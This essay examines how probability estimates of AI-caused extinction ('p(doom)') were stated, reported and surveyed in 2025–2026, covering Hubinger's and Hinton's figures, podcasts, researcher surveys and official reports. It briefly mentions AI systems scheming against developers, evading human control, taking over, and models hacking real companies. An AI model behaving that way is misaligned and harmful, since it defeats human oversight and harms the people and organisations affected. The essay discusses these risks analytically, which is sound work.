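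A narrower question avoids many of the objections to p(doom). One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" was a perfectly reasonable question, and that it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of takeover without giving an overall estimate. Anyone trying to prevent a takeover needs a rough idea of how likely it is. But the commenter found other numbers more useful in practice, such as the risk if AI systems are scheming against their developers, or if a careful company has a three-year lead. Those estimates can change what a researcher works on next, and a researcher who dislikes being asked for a p(doom) could still publish them.

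## What changed in interviews, surveys and official reports

In response to these criticisms, interviewers could stop asking for one overall probability, speakers could specify the outcome, period and conditions they have in mind, and institutions could replace undated questions with ones that can be resolved by a set date. These changes alone wouldn't show that a breakdown of an estimate, an objection from forecasters or a refusal to give an estimate caused them. People had other reasons to talk differently about AI in 2026, when AI agents hacked a real company. Good evidence of a cause would be a survey designer who cites the objection, or a figure in the news that exists only because somebody asked a narrower question.

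### Hubinger's estimate and how it spread

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

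Hubinger later clarified that current models pose little risk. Western Standard quotes him as worrying about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same. Financial Express stressed that the estimate was his own, not a forecast by Anthropic.

His post specifies an outcome (everyone dies) and a period (ten years), which is more than most people specify when they state a p(doom). It doesn't state any conditions or break the estimate into parts, though the clarification suggests a way to do the latter. If nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, his figure is roughly the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone before the ten years are up.

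If Hubinger thinks superintelligence is 90% likely by 2036, his estimate implies a chance of more than 11% that it kills everyone by then if it arrives. If he thinks it is only 20% likely, the implied chance is more than 50%. These would be very different views of how hard alignment is, and readers can't tell which is closer to his. He also didn't say whether he assumed companies or governments would slow down.

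Journalists nearly always repeated the number and the outcome, but were less careful with the rest of the estimate. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gave the period as ten years in the article, but changed it to "this decade" in the summary at the top. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. The chance by then would be lower still if most of the danger came from systems that nobody has built yet.

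Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate and added a condition he hadn't stated, "without proper safeguards". With that condition, the figure no longer describes the overall risk, which someone who expects proper safeguards would put lower.

L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* and 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, both wrongly credited the 10% to Coxon. Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but hadn't put a percentage on it.

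Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* noted that the risk was slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the 2026 American football playoffs. Anyone can check a playoff forecast within months, and bookmakers have decades of results to work from. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* was more critical. It contrasted the precise-sounding numbers with the sparse details and quoted Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute as saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable.

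Hubinger's deadline resolves part of Khlaaf's objection, since people alive in 2036 could say that the extinction hadn't happened. Their survival wouldn't prove Hubinger wrong, because he may have given it a chance of nearly 90%.

### Hinton's answer

On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he agreed that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone in the next ten years. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He also thought it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

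He may rule out 1% because he thinks such a low figure requires more confidence than anyone has. That would be consistent with his view that nobody can estimate the risk, even though ruling out a number sounds like an estimate. Someone who sees even a one-in-ten chance that the true risk is 20% should put the overall risk at 2% or more.

Derbyshire then repeated Hinton's answer without the deadline, and he said "Yes". NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reproduces the clip that *Newsnight* posted, in which she responds, "Wow… oh my God." The deadline mattered a great deal to Hinton's view. 凤凰网 reports that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may come within ten.

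In October Hinton told the Guardian that the chance of AI causing human extinction over the next few decades was 10–20%. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he was answering Jensen Huang, who had complained that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into.

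This concedes much of Huang's point. Hinton had already said on CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", as IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. The comparison with the car still works, because a passenger who merely suspects a 10% risk has a good reason to stay out. But the comparison doesn't justify distinguishing 10% from 20% or tracking small changes in Hinton's number.

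Used like this, the number is a way to get attention. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) lists this among the common purposes of a prediction. Harford worries that AI companies are now drawing people's limited attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

### Podcasts and filmed interviews

*Doom Debates* still has a jingle for the question "What's your P(Doom)?" In December 2025, the economist Noah Smith gave the show's host, Liron Shapira, a 0.1% chance of extinction. When Smith returned a couple of months later, he gave roughly 10%. Shapira treated this as a tenfold increase in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, although going from 0.1% to 10% is a hundredfold increase.

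Smith's new figure covers either extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and he thought he might earlier have put collapse at about 1%. His estimate for a godlike superintelligence had hardly moved. The extra risk came from what he called a "genie", an extremely capable and autonomous AI with no stable goals of its own, so somebody could tell it to design and release a virus. He had added a new danger, although the title makes it sound as though he had become more worried about the same one. Listeners learned this because Shapira reminded him that they had discussed different senses of doom.

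The definition mattered even more in November 2026, in Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. His guest, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan, the critic of these estimates), put his p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero", but gave a 5% chance that people will have replaced every human body with silicon by then. If that counts as doom, his p(doom) is 5%. They discussed his number seven minutes into the episode, but didn't reach the segment on defining doom until 25 minutes in.

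In December, in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira asked both guests and his own producer for their p(doom). The conversation later turned to whether rogue AI or human misuse was the more likely danger. Shapira had already been using p(doom) to open longer discussions, and these episodes show that he kept doing so despite criticism of the practice, with some room to discuss definitions and causes after the number was given.

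At a live session at Manifest 2026, a gathering that draws many forecasters, the producer polled the audience on p(doom) in less than a minute and a half. He then spent more than 40 minutes on what the show calls the Doom Train, a list of eleven "stops" at which people reject the argument for a high estimate. In Shapira's list, some people get off at the first stop because they don't expect AGI soon, and others at the eighth because they think researchers can align superintelligence. The last stop covers complaints about the reasoning itself, including forecasters' main objection to the question, that nobody can put a probability on doom.

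This is Carlsmith's approach without the probabilities. It quickly shows where two people disagree, and listeners don't have to multiply anything. But it works badly for people who have some doubt at every stop. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of getting past each stop, given the earlier ones, would never feel that they had got off the train, yet their chance of reaching the end is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. The session can't show this without putting the probabilities back. There is no sign that Carlsmith's report inspired the format, since people who argue about AI were listing objections long before he wrote it.

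Nanda, who had once declined to give a p(doom), put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10% in a series of filmed interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released after Coxon's resignation. He called that number absurdly high. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't a representative sample.

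### Ten statements compared

The table below lists ten statements from 2025 and 2026. Six come from interviews and posts already described. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is the source for Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose figure it gives second-hand. Christiano's statement comes from Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Kokotajlo's figure accompanies *AI 2040*.

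| Speaker | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | All humans die | Ten years | None | None |
| Hinton (September) | 10% "not unreasonable" | All humans die | Ten years, from the question | None | None |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None | None | None |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None | None | None |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | None |
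| Smith | About 10% | Extinction or collapse of civilisation | None | None | By type of AI |
| Prakash Narayanan | 0% | All humans die | By 2050 | None | 5% for a change of bodies |
| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None | None |
| Alexander | 20% | AI wants to eliminate humanity | None | AI passes the point of no return, given current safety efforts | 30% for other permanent damage if not |
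| Kokotajlo | About 15% | Total catastrophe | None | The US and China agree to slow down | Separate odds for the agreement |

The sample was hand-picked, and it included Alexander and Kokotajlo because their written estimates state conditions, so the proportions are not evidence of how people in general answer. The sample does show that similar numbers can refer to different outcomes and time periods. Hubinger, Hinton, Nanda and Smith all gave figures at or just above 10%, but Nanda set no deadline and Smith included disasters with survivors.

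Every speaker named an outcome, although "total catastrophe" is vague. Only half gave any time period. Only Williams gave both a period and a condition, and his condition makes a large difference. If he thought regulation or a slowdown was 60% likely and would cut the risk to 5%, his overall estimate would be 31% (40% × 70% + 60% × 5%), less than half the number in the headline.

Christiano's row fits worst with the hope that more people would give separate probabilities for each outcome. He had published such a breakdown in 2023. In September 2026, addressing a much larger audience, he warned about one outcome without giving a number. He specified loss of control, which is more precise than "doom", but readers can't tell from "meaningful" whether he had moved from his earlier 22% for takeover.

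### Surveys of researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It ran its latest published round in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Of the 1,580 respondents, 1,489 answered a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Smartmania reports that their median estimate was 10% and their mean 18%, and that about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part.

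A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. The writer Richard Hanania concluded that the field can't agree on anything. He may be right, but even people who agreed would have given somewhat different answers to the question. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question covers two outcomes, sets no deadline, and requires respondents to guess how governments will react. One of Hanania's readers suspected that some of the optimists were counting on a ban or strict regulation.

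The median has doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean has risen only from 16.2% to 18%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of them change their minds. The mean is therefore probably the better guide here to how much opinion moved.

AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it uses four versions of its question about AI doom, one of which sets a limit of 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that the result is robust. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version.

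The similar medians suggest that careless wording had little effect on the answers. But adding a deadline should lower an estimate unless people expect almost all of the danger to come before it, so some respondents may have been reporting how worried they felt, whatever the exact question. Wording does matter elsewhere in such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that experts have given substantially different answers when questions were framed differently.

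At a public event at Harvard, organisers adapted the AI Impacts question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, presumably to ask what happens if nobody restrains AI. The average answer before the event was 50.5%. The new wording was closer to the conditional estimates Yudkowsky wanted, but the result doesn't show how the condition affected the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

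The original wording is still in use. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 question word for word in November. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the human researchers, that range was 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked the models for a range around each estimate and the most likely cause, both of which critics of single numbers had requested. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

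Kauk doubts that the models' estimates are independent judgements, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Smith arrived at 10% after arguing with several AI models until they raised their estimates from 1.5% to 10%, and then finding many answers around 10% in a 2023 study of AI insiders. If the models had learned from surveys like that one, he may have counted the same opinions twice.

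Kauk's study also suggests why surveys keep reusing old questions. He could compare the models' answers with the researchers' only because he had kept the original wording. AI Impacts has the same reason to keep its question unchanged, since answers to a better one couldn't be compared directly with earlier results. The objection that an estimate can't be scored matters little to someone whose aim is to track opinion.

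MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks to find out which ones to tackle first. They set a threshold for catastrophic harm and a five-year period, and asked about two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carry on as they are and one in which they adopt practical safeguards. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 18 of the risks have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first scenario, compared with five in the second.

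This gives an outcome, a period, conditions and a breakdown. None of the ten speakers in the table gave all four. A government still can't use it to work out which safeguard is most valuable, because the second scenario combines them. The researchers justify their design by the needs of risk management, which explains it well enough without reference to the debate about p(doom).

Other researchers ask people what they want done about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a November survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Respondents can answer that question without defining doom, but their answers don't show how large a risk they think would justify slowing or stopping development.

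### Official and company reports

Official bodies have mostly described the danger in words rather than numbers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that today's deployed systems cannot take control of humanity. IBTimes cites that conclusion without a probability. The conclusion is more useful than calling the risk "low", because it states what the systems can't do and researchers could find evidence against it. But it concerns current systems, while Hubinger's estimate is almost entirely about future ones.

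According to Western Standard, Anthropic's most recent risk report rated the risk from its models as minimal in several categories, but the company also warned that AI research could lead to much more powerful systems through recursive self-improvement. The ratings apply to Anthropic's own models, so they don't contradict its head of alignment science, who puts the chance of human extinction at more than 10%.

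Readers also have no clear way to combine ratings like "low" and "minimal" over time. If a company called a 1% chance of catastrophe from each new model "low", ten such models with independent risks would have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. No company is known to reason like this, but someone who read only "low" in report after report couldn't rule it out. Stating a threshold would fix the problem, even if the estimate behind it were rough.

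In March 2026, Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Asked about Coxon's resignation, the British government pointed to its testing of new models and promised policy "grounded in the evidence". It didn't dispute Hubinger's 10% or offer another figure.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a clearer origin. Its sponsors introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July, after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The bill would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public. That month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on slowing AI development. The bill and the letter came weeks before Hubinger's post, so his number can't have caused either, though it may have helped the bill afterwards.

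Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think that talk of p(doom) is driving policy attention "to an unprecedented degree". They wrote this in Normal Tech when they reposted their essay in 2026, and added that they weren't trying to make safety advocates stop using probabilities, "not that we'd succeed even if we tried". Interviews over the following months showed they were right that advocates would keep using them. But they wrote the essay for policymakers, so whether governments rely on such figures is a fairer test of its success than whether podcast guests do. Official statements are cautiously worded, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have wanted, but governments already avoided percentages for this risk before the essay, and no official in the episodes above credits them.

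### A number that came from a narrower question

The strongest evidence for a traceable effect is in the press. In a September article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, Bloomberg asked whether AI will kill us all. Its best answer was that nobody knows, and its second best was "probably not", though it considered the odds worryingly high. It cited the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of experts and forecasters for the chance that AI kills at least 10% of the world's population.

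That figure exists only because the institute asked people about a specific outcome and date, so its work changed what Bloomberg's readers saw. The question in the headline was still about everyone dying. A hurried reader could mistake the panel's number for an estimate of extinction, although a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far more likely than one that kills all of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about outcomes that readers can check almost immediately. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted AI would, by the end of 2026, complete with an 80% success rate software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Such forecasts are less newsworthy than Hubinger's, and Bloomberg had no obvious way to turn them into an answer about human survival.

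Some writers define the outcome without the backing of a forecasting institute. In October the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had just agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He began by defining "x-risk" as extinction caused by AI, then considered whether mathematicians should help if they could lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. With more than eight billion people alive, that would save over eight million lives on average. This calculation works because everyone dies in the outcome he defined. If he had used "doom" to include a takeover that people survive, he would have needed to know how much of the 0.1 points came from each outcome.
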